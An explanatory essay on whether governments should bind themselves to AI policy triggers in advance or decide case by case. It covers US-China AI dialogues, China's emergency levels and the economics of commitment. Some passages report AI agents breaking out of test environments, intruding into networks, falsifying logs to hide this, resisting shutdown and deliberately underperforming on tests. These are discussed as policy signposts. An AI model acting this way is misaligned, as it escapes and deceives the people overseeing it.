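# Precommitted triggers and discretionary reassessment in great-power AI strategy

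## What is a precommitted trigger, and what is the alternative?

A precommitted trigger is a government's advance decision to change what it does if a named event occurs. The alternative, discretionary reassessment, is to wait for the event and decide then. Governments face this choice with any technology whose course they can't predict. The choice is more pressing with AI because a new capability may arrive faster than a government can write a new policy.

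Suppose that in 2026 a US administration decides that the United States will propose a mutual slowdown to China if any AI system can carry out AI research from start to finish without human direction. Three years later, under a different administration, government testers report that a system at an American laboratory passes most of their tests for this ability but fails a few. The laboratory thinks the failures matter a lot. China's best system seems to be about eight months behind. The new president never agreed to the plan. Some advisers argue that a slowdown would give up the US lead, while others argue that the lead is what would make China accept.

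If the earlier decision to make the offer was only a memo, the president is about as free to refuse as if nobody had written it. If Congress turned the decision into law, or the previous president announced it to Beijing, refusing has consequences. Much of the debate is about how serious those consequences should be, and whether it is wise to create them at all.

A posture is a state's overall line on AI, such as racing, restraining development or negotiating limits. A signpost is something a government watches because a change in it would affect whether the posture still fits. In this case, the signpost is the ability of AI systems to do AI research. The threshold is the value or event at which the signpost counts as crossed, here "start to finish, without human direction". A trigger is a threshold joined to a stated response, which in this case is the offer to China. Precommitment is a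 decision now that makes it damaging or impossible to act otherwise later. A government can have a trigger with almost no precommitment, as with the memo, or bind itself without a trigger, for example by signing an unconditional ban.

A trigger also needs an existing posture to change, and the United States may not have a very settled one. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argued that a comprehensive national strategy was getting relatively little attention even after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They offered six archetypal strategies as a starting point.

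### From automatic response to free judgement

Governments can bind themselves more or less tightly, and it helps to mark four steps along the way.

The tightest kind of precommitted trigger is an automatic response, where the measure takes effect once the signpost crosses the threshold, with no further decision about whether to act. A statute could do this for a domestic measure. For example, it could make federal approval for training runs above a certain size lapse on the day a testing body certifies the capability. A mutual slowdown can't be legislated this way because it needs China's agreement, so a government can automate at most its offer or its own half of the bargain. Even an automatic response requires judgement, because somebody still has to certify that the capability is there.

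A looser form is the presumed response with override, in which the measure goes ahead unless a named official stops it through a set procedure, such as a written finding to Congress. An escape clause similarly sets the conditions under which a government may depart from its commitment, or the consequences of departing.

A mandatory review requires the government to reconsider the question by a deadline, without committing it to a particular answer. Either a date or an AI capability can trigger the review.

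Free judgement is the pure form of discretionary reassessment. The government sets no response in advance and deliberates if and when someone in charge thinks it should.

The biggest difference in this range is probably between an override and a review, because they have opposite defaults. If the president is distracted or the cabinet is deadlocked, the offer to China goes ahead under an override, while under a review the posture stays as it was. It is therefore useful to ask what would happen under any proposed trigger if nobody acted.

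Some triggers add restraint, like the slowdown offer or a new licensing rule. Others relax it, for instance by lifting controls once inspections prove workable, or by resuming development if the other side cheats. The two kinds seem to call for different standards of proof. Someone who mainly fears a dangerous system will want to add restraint on suggestive evidence and relax it only on solid evidence, while someone who mainly fears being overtaken by China will want the reverse. Drafters have to choose between these views when they set the threshold, however well they write the trigger.

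A government can make its promise to itself or to a rival. A promise to itself can stay in a planning document that no foreigner ever sees. It helps the government prepare, because the tests exist, the offer is drafted, and the negotiators know who they are. Its weakness is that whoever made it can cancel it. In governments, unlike individuals, the people who make a promise are often not the people who must carry it out, as in the opening case. A promise to a rival works only if the rival knows about it, but it may also change what the rival does. The two kinds of promise come from separate literatures, and their advice conflicts.

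### The planners' version

The promise to oneself comes from long-range planning. RAND researchers were helping the US Army think thirty years ahead, and the usual method of extrapolating current trends into one likely future was working poorly. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) proposed starting from the existing plan instead. Planners first list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan. Next they pick out those that plausible events could overturn within the planning period, and define signposts for them. They then take shaping actions to keep an assumption true (or to break it, if that would be better) and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. An American plan to race on AI might assume, for example, that China stays a year behind or that laboratories can control what they build, and each assumption would need its own signposts.

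Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". "Clearly" is the hard part, because the indication has to be unambiguous and ideally hard to fake. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would go on as the world's policeman, and the planners asked what would show that the United Nations had taken over. One UN intervention wouldn't settle it, and they thought even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts wouldn't. Signposts for weapons technology were easier to find, because armies demonstrate new systems before they field them and the lag between the two is fairly well known. AI has signposts of both sorts. A test of whether a model can find software flaws looks like the weapons case, while "AI now decides the balance of power" looks much more like the UN case.

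Dewar and colleagues' example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell shows how much a signpost differs from a trigger. Shell was weighing an expensive gas platform whose economics depended on Europe limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Its planners worked out what a Soviet opening would look like and named people who might lead it, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. This was an impressive signpost, but it is much less clear what Shell did in response. Dewar and colleagues took the story from a book by the planner Peter Schwartz and could only presume that the company followed its prepared responses.

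In a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar says explicitly that a signpost calls for some management or planning action but doesn't dictate which. In his running example of a dinner on a restaurant patio, a forecast of rain means it may be time to postpone or move indoors. On the four-step range, such a signpost is a mandatory review.

Water managers went further towards fixed responses. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined a descendant of Dewar's method with a way of mapping which actions can follow which. Their central concept is the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date of that point varies with the scenario, and they think it only needs to be roughly right. Planners choose later actions beforehand and hold them back until a signpost reaches a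 critical value. (They use "trigger" for the critical value, without the response.)

The method they inherited has four kinds of response. Defensive actions protect the basic plan without changing it, corrective actions adjust it, and capitalizing actions exploit good news. Reassessment is for when the assumptions critical to the plan are clearly no longer valid. In AI strategy, going from racing to negotiating is more than an adjustment to a plan. It seems to call for reassessment, in which even these planners analyze the whole question afresh.

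Flood planning for the Thames estuary uses precommitted triggers. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes how planners name a driver such as climate change, choose indicators such as sea level, set the value of each indicator at which they must intervene, list possible interventions, and estimate how long each would take to plan and build. For example, the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London from tidal floods, must close no more than 50 times a year on average, to leave time for maintenance. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* reports that new projections of closures moved the first deadline for raising London's defences from 2065 to 2050, while the limit stayed the same. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* also schedules a check of the indicators every five years, an update of the plan every ten, and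 a decision on the barrier's future by 2040.

This should reassure us only somewhat about AI, because anyone can count barrier closures and the planners have decades. There is also little evidence that the methods work. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Haasnoot and colleagues repeat the point and call their own case study of the Rhine delta illustrative because of its many simplifications.

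### Schelling's version

A rival state may change its behaviour if it learns of a threshold, whereas floodwater rises the same whether or not the Environment Agency publishes its thresholds. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) worked out the consequences of such a response, starting from the idea that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

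Schelling's example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer just declares that he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling noted that the seller can still offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. For governments, he suggested commitments that are harder to undo, such as negotiating under a law that Congress won't be back in time to change, or making public statements that stir up opinion against any concession. He also warned that both sides can bind themselves to incompatible positions, which leaves them with no deal.

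A threat needs a precommitted trigger because, once it has failed to deter, the threatener usually has no reason to carry it out. Schelling therefore wanted "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". If the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in agreeing that nobody has crossed them. In 1950, for example, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Its announcement wasn't very believable, because it had never set the base amounts and nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything.

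This is close to the opposite of Dewar's advice, which is to use the signpost to start people thinking, because Schelling wants the thinking finished before the moment comes. Both can be right, since they are solving different problems, but a government that wants one trigger to serve both purposes will have to compromise. Schelling's essay also contains a caveat that seems to apply strongly to AI. Where behaviour builds up gradually, he wrote, it may be impossible to define a critical point clearly enough to persuade anyone, and a series of small penalties for small steps may be more credible.

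The slowdown in the opening case is mostly a promise in Schelling's sense, meaning a commitment made to the other party. Promises are necessary whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. In one of his games, both players gain from cooperating, but each gains most by cheating while the other cooperates, so without enforceable promises they both end up worse off. One binding promise is enough if they move in turn, as long as the player who can't make one goes first, but both must be able to bind themselves if they move at the same time. Two states holding back AI development month after month look more like the simultaneous version. On that reading, an American trigger, however well built, is not enough for a slowdown, because the other state must also be able to bind itself.

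Schelling later applied self-commitment to problems of self-management, as he mentions in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short retrospective from 1993.

### If-then commitments

In AI, companies were the first to adopt the idea. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, on what he called if-then commitments. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developer names a capability X and a set of safeguards Y, and promises that any model with X will have Y. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

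His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, he specifies a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model can do that may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this shouldn't even keep the model.

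Part of the appeal was political. People who expected the capability soon could support the commitment because it would soon take effect, and people who expected it late or never could support it because it would require little beyond running the tests. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar frameworks, though developers have since rewritten some of their promises.

According to Karnofsky, the scheme needs qualified outside auditors and evaluations that can detect when a model is near the tripwire. Because evaluations can miss abilities that better prompting would bring out, it also needs a buffer, so that the response starts before the capability is clearly present. In the long run it needs regulation and probably international coordination, since he didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also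 thought the scheme was a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents.

He suggested an escape clause that, until enforcement arrives, would let a developer stop complying if some actor outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. One of a few cautious companies might not use that exception for years, but it could apply almost all the time to the United States and China, since each can usually find grounds to say the other is close. Enforcement is even harder to reproduce between states. A government can hold a company to its if-then commitment, but no authority stands above the two states, so their commitments would have to rest on domestic law or on the rival's response to a breach.

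## Have the United States and China committed themselves to any AI triggers?

The United States and China have probably not committed themselves to any AI triggers, at least in public. By late November 2026 the two governments had promised to keep humans in charge of some military decisions, begun a dialogue on AI, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China also had a scale of AI emergencies with set responses, though companies carry out most of them. None of these arrangements commits either government to change its posture when a particular event occurs. Either government could still have a trigger in a classified plan or a little-noticed document.

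This section also covers two kinds of commitment besides triggers and mandatory reviews. An unconditional promise applies however AI develops, and a duty to notify requires one side to tell the other about an event.

### Promises about human control

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a promise about AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described it in May 2026 as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements from a nonprofit that worries about superhuman AI, describes a narrower promise that AI should not control the weapons. The newspaper's version would seem to rule out an AI system that sorts early-warning data for a human commander, while MIRI's would allow it.

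This promise is unconditional on either reading. It covers today's AI systems and much better ones, so nobody has to measure a capability or declare that a threshold has been crossed. It also gives neither government any guidance about what to do as AI improves.

The promise was probably easy to make, because neither side much wanted to do the opposite. Their broader talks had gone badly. When a US delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times. The two governments still had not agreed on how dangerous AI was when they made their promise about nuclear weapons later that year.

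A second, much less solid promise came out of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. These two statements differ, because an AI system that picked targets on its own in a small border clash would violate the first but perhaps not the second.

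VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither version appears in any written statement from the talks. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to always remain under human control, but the account contains no military clause. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. This is a weak commitment by Schelling's standard, since a government could use AI quite freely in war and still claim to have kept its word.

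Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by KJZZ, found no details about what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Without these details, we can't say which kind of commitment this is.

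### The dialogue and the incident channel

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first between their governments since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first session around the time of their economic talks of 20 to 23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* (Global Times). Xi was in Washington for a summit the same week, and both governments then published what they had agreed.

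*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council passages on AI, which are almost identical. Each government agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where the State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026" where the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

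Neither passage about the incident channel creates a duty to notify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent returned to the subject in a November speech, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel would ensure that either side can promptly warn the other about serious incidents, which describes an ability to warn rather than an obligation.

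Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory's test and gets into an American hospital's network. Beijing could choose to call Washington through the channel, but it would have to weigh the embarrassment, and what the call would reveal about the system, against the chance that Washington mistakes the accident for an attack. Xiao thinks that chance is considerable, because distrustful governments may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate act. The channel could therefore be quite useful in a crisis, even though it doesn't commit either government to act.

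The dialogue is a bit like the mandatory review described earlier, since it has a deadline, but it requires the two sides to exchange views, not to reconsider their own policies. The deadline also doesn't depend on what AI systems can do. If a system began to carry out AI research without human direction the day after a session, nothing in the agreed passages would bring the next session forward.

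It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. VOA had reported that it would probably happen around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but a conversation between presidents is not a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026; roughly, "what the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next") still listed the next round for November and did not mention that a session had happened. The known results from that month therefore come from the summit. They are Bessent's account of the military promise and Trump's announcement of guardrails.

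Later sessions could produce something firmer. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent thought future talks could cover protocols for responding to critical threats, such as uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments. Such a protocol might be a real trigger, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an uncontrollable agent and how to respond to one. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is close to the if-then commitments that companies have made, but backed by two governments.

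### China's four levels of emergency

The closest thing to a published trigger is a set of domestic practice guidelines for AI emergencies that the Chinese standards body TC260 released in September 2025. The guidelines, which Concordia AI summarized in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. They grade an incident by the importance of the services or data it affects, the business loss and the harm to society.

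| Level | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2 | Major | Mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3 | Significant | |
| 4 | General | |

A company that provides AI services is supposed to prepare a response plan, watch its systems for warning signs, classify any incident, and then contain it, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. These provisions have the form of triggers, since they set thresholds and state responses. The company also has to notify regulators of significant incidents, but that duty is to its own government and does not commit China to notify the United States.

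The emergency levels don't change China's national policy on AI development, however. A level 1 emergency could shut down a chatbot while that policy continued unchanged. The levels also measure harm that has already happened, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire is an ability that testers are supposed to find before anyone uses it. Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the guidelines. An agent that copied itself out of a test environment and then did no damage would be hard to place on the scale.

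TC260 has since paid more attention to such cases. MIRI quotes its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, on the possibility that self-improving AI could advance beyond what humans can anticipate and control. The framework also covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed on tests or broke containment. These would make reasonable signposts. But in the passage on self-improvement, the committee asks for "attention and vigilance", which falls well short of a threshold with a response. Xi went a little further in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. A government would need all of these to run a trigger, but it could also build them without committing in advance to any change in its posture.

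At least one Chinese expert seems to doubt that fixed thresholds are the right goal. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national-security think tank, reportedly argued in September 2026 that no single threshold can stay valid, and suggested using changes in risk and levels of response instead. There is a good case for this, since it resembles Schelling's advice to attach small penalties to small steps where no critical point is clear, and a government may find it easier to admit that things have gone from level 3 to level 2 than to announce that the world has changed. But a boundary between two levels is itself a threshold, and somebody still has to decide when a risk has crossed it. If the levels can move as AI changes, a government could also move them to avoid responding.

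### What would have to come first

Several experts told VOA in the autumn of 2026 that they expected modest results from the dialogue, most likely a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff.

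The order makes sense because a government can't share what it doesn't know. China's guidelines cover part of the first step, with the gaps described above. Xiao says both countries still need to build significant capacity inside government, since much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies and universities. He would start with a simpler step, designating emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce a channel but no process.

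Agreeing on the threshold looks harder still. Triolo thought a likely threshold would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Two incidents that VOA mentions show how much these thresholds differ. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's threshold would cover the first incident but not the second, because Australia is neither the United States nor China. Chan's might cover neither, since a break-in may cause little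 immediate damage.

Triolo's version would give earlier warning, but it would also have Washington call Beijing about an American company's agents on an American website. US officials might understandably resist that, and Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affected the command and control of nuclear weapons. The two governments would probably find that threshold the easiest to agree on, although they will presumably face smaller incidents first.

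Starting small has a precedent in the two countries' military maritime agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the experience of this and similar arrangements. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes postponing red lines and restrictions on releasing models until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

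Even a perfect notification system wouldn't be a posture-changing trigger, because the two governments could tell each other about every incident and keep racing. For a notification to act as a trigger, they would have to agree in advance on how they will respond to it, and so far neither has shown much interest in doing that.

### Why neither government has gone further

President Trump doesn't want the United States to slow down on AI. After the September summit, around the time CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) appeared, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen in November he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need watching. According to NPR, he has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take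 the lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said of the contest, on his return from Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins".

If he is right about the stakes, a trigger that slows AI development is a bad idea, because the capabilities that would set it off would also show that the race was nearly over, and the leader would have to stop just before winning. The argument is much weaker if the leader can't control what it has built, because then there may be nothing to win. Bessent's position is more defensive. He says American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models that attackers are already using.

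People who have negotiated with Beijing or worked on China policy have other doubts. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the 2024 talks, urged the Trump administration to keep its expectations realistic. The newspaper describes a pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, as Washington now believes happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up.

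Some of the pressure for restraint comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination on the speed of AI progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that warned about humanity losing control and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to the essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her proposal isn't a trigger either, because she wants restraint now, whatever the next test shows.

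Beijing's stated objection is mostly about who sets the threshold. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) described terms for the talks that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster published at the end of August 2026. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States would have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. All the parties would also have to decide together how to distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. According to the account, the United States was trying to make its own safety boundaries everyone's default rules. This worry isn't unreasonable, because whoever chooses the threshold could put it just above what its own laboratories have already built.

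The post set a public condition of sorts. The first session of the dialogue took place about three weeks later, and the passages on AI that the governments published afterwards include nothing about American companies' rules. Perhaps Beijing didn't regard an exchange of views as substantive. Or officials may never have felt bound by a social media post, even one on an account that often signals official thinking.

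China's aims for the dialogue are less clear. Xiao, who favours the talks, complained in September that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. He also advised both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

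Sullivan recalled that the incoming Trump team hadn't seemed particularly interested in talks with China about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, this changed because both capitals were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. When the joint guardrails were announced, Trump was also under pressure over technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In both cases an event changed American policy without any published trigger, which is how discretionary reassessment is supposed to work. But China had no way of knowing beforehand that a model like Mythos would persuade the United States to negotiate, and it is no better able to predict what would make the United States withdraw.

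## When does binding in advance beat judging at the time?

Binding in advance can protect a government from a temptation it expects to face. It can also change what companies and rivals do today, because they know what the government will do later. Judging at the time lets the government use what it has learned by then. Economists have studied this trade-off for about fifty years, mostly for central banks and savers.

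According to a 1988 review by the economist Fischer, an objection weakened the general case for monetary rules until 1977. A government with discretion could adopt any good policy without being bound to it, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule.

### Why a government may not want to carry out its own plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977) answered the objection in *Rules Rather than Discretion* by showing that a government can do worse by always making the best decision available at the time than by following a rule. This is true even when the government knows what its actions will do and everyone agrees on its aims. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interests.

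Judging at the time can go wrong because people act on what they expect the government to do later. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once the houses are there, though, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, even at considerable cost. People expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. If the government could have ruled out levees in advance, rational people would have stayed away. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today, "no levees", is not the one the same government will want to carry out later.

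Kydland and Prescott show where the difference arises with a two-period model. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, the public takes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People choose x₁ partly on the basis of what they expect π₂ to be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government with a free hand picks the best π₂ and treats x₁ as fixed. A government that chooses π₂ in advance also has to count this term:

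∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. The term before the bracket is how much the later policy changes people's earlier behaviour, and the bracket is how much that change matters to society, both directly and through what people do next. If either factor is zero, judging at the time and binding in advance lead to the same policy.

This argument supports a trigger only if somebody will act differently because of it. If the planned response is to stockpile medical supplies, it probably makes little difference whether anyone expects it. The argument applies much better to AI companies. Suppose the United States says it will not allow any model that can do AI research by itself to run outside a secure facility. A company spends $100 billion on ordinary data centres anyway, and by the time it has the model, thousands of jobs depend on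 them. The least bad policy may then be to let the model run there under light conditions, as the company could have foreseen when it chose what to build.

Patents are the other example in the 1977 paper. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone use it, but a government that always did this would soon have fewer inventions. A deal with China could go wrong in the same way. Suppose Washington promised to relax its chip controls after China admitted inspectors to its data centres. Washington would have less reason to keep the promise once the inspectors had seen everything, and Beijing would expect this and keep them out. A binding trigger for relaxing the controls could solve the problem, provided Beijing believed it would be honoured.

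A rule in this sense can respond to events. Kydland and Prescott say in a footnote that uncertainty isn't the central issue, because policies can depend on whatever people later observe. A precommitted trigger is a rule of this kind, but it can depend only on conditions that its drafters thought to include and that somebody can observe, which is a serious restriction for AI.

The argument also applies less well to a new president who never agreed to the old plan, because Kydland and Prescott assume that the government's aims stay the same. If the new president has different aims, binding him may serve his predecessor's, but it doesn't solve time inconsistency. Binding him would need another defence, such as that both presidents would want China to be able to rely on American promises.

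### Rules with a way out

Inflation was the main case in this literature, and the research on escape clauses grew out of it. In Kydland and Prescott's version, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that can set policy as it goes is therefore tempted to create a little surprise inflation. People learn to expect it, so inflation ends up higher with no gain in jobs. A strict promise of stable prices avoids this, but it could also stop the central bank from helping in a severe recession.

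Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, looked for an institution that could combine commitment with flexibility. In her model, a policymaker appoints a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the policymaker does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too little when output falls. The policymaker therefore keeps the option of dismissing the banker, though doing so brings a loss. That loss outweighs the benefit of dismissal in an ordinary downturn, so the banker can keep to the low-inflation policy. In an extreme downturn, the policymaker would gain from dismissal, and the threat of it forces the banker to do more to support output.

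This arrangement can beat both a pure rule and pure discretion. If the policymaker can dismiss the banker without penalty, the policymaker has full discretion again. If the penalty is so high that nobody would ever dismiss the banker, the banker's policy is effectively fixed. The institution's designer can choose either extreme or any penalty in between, so the best choice is at least as good as either extreme and will often be better. A moderate penalty works well when the usual temptations are small and the real emergencies are large.

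In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider a person deciding how much to save. She wants to keep her options open because she expects to learn more about her needs later, but she also wants to remove some options because she expects to be tempted to spend. They ask which choices she should rule out in advance. They find that the solution always includes a minimum level of savings, and they work out when that minimum is the only restriction she needs.

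A minimum savings requirement makes sense because the saver is tempted to save too little, not too much. There is little reason to worry about her judgement when she wants to save a lot. When she wants to save nothing, she may have a real emergency or may just want a holiday, and if the rule allowed exceptions for emergencies, she would be tempted to call the holiday one. A minimum without exceptions prevents this, though it will occasionally hurt her in a real emergency.

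An AI version would set a minimum response. If testers certified a dangerous capability, the government might have to secure the model against theft and halt larger training runs for 60 days, and the president could choose to do more. This works well if the main temptation is to do too little. After a frightening accident, the temptation might be to do too much, and a minimum wouldn't help. People who mainly fear losing to China would probably want a maximum instead, such as a limit on how long any halt can last without a new decision.

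Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results. They showed that the best arrangement can include money-burning, a penalty that destroys value and benefits no one. The penalty can fall even on the person who needs money most, because it lets someone with a real emergency get more flexibility by giving up something that a merely tempted person would rather keep. An override that damages a president's reputation works similarly, and it will sometimes damage a president who was right to use it.

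Halac and Yared study the trade-off for a government that is biased towards the present. Only the government sees the shocks that hit the economy, so its fiscal rule must rely on what it reports. They note that no fiscal constitution can specify a response to every shock, so some discretion may be best. Secrecy creates a similar problem for AI. Congress and the public can't check everything that a laboratory and the White House know about a model, so a president with a good reason to ignore a trigger may look exactly like one with a bad reason.

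### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are hypothetical, and nobody has estimated them for AI. Suppose a government is racing and should switch to restraint if a certain danger is present. The probability of that danger is 0.2. The government loses 100 if it fails to switch when the danger is present, 20 if it switches needlessly, and nothing if it makes the right choice.

A fixed trigger catches 80 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases. Missed dangers add 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 to the expected loss, and false alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, for a total of 5.6.

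Free judgement is more accurate because officials can use everything they know on the day. It catches 95 percent of dangers with a 5 percent false alarm rate, for an expected loss of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. So far there is no reason to have a trigger.

Suppose officials reach the right view, but leaders talk themselves out of a share q of the switches they ought to make on that view, saying that the test was flawed or that the decision can wait until after the election. Dismissing real dangers adds 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 × q = 19q to the expected loss, while dismissing false alarms saves 0.8 × 0.05 × 20 × q = 0.8q. The expected loss becomes 1.8 + 18.2q, which passes 5.6 when q is about 21 percent. Above that share, the government would do better with the clumsier trigger.

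Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model what they call quasi commitment. Their central bank makes the best plan it can, then breaks it with a fixed probability that the public knows. Full commitment and full discretion are the two ends of the range of possible probabilities.

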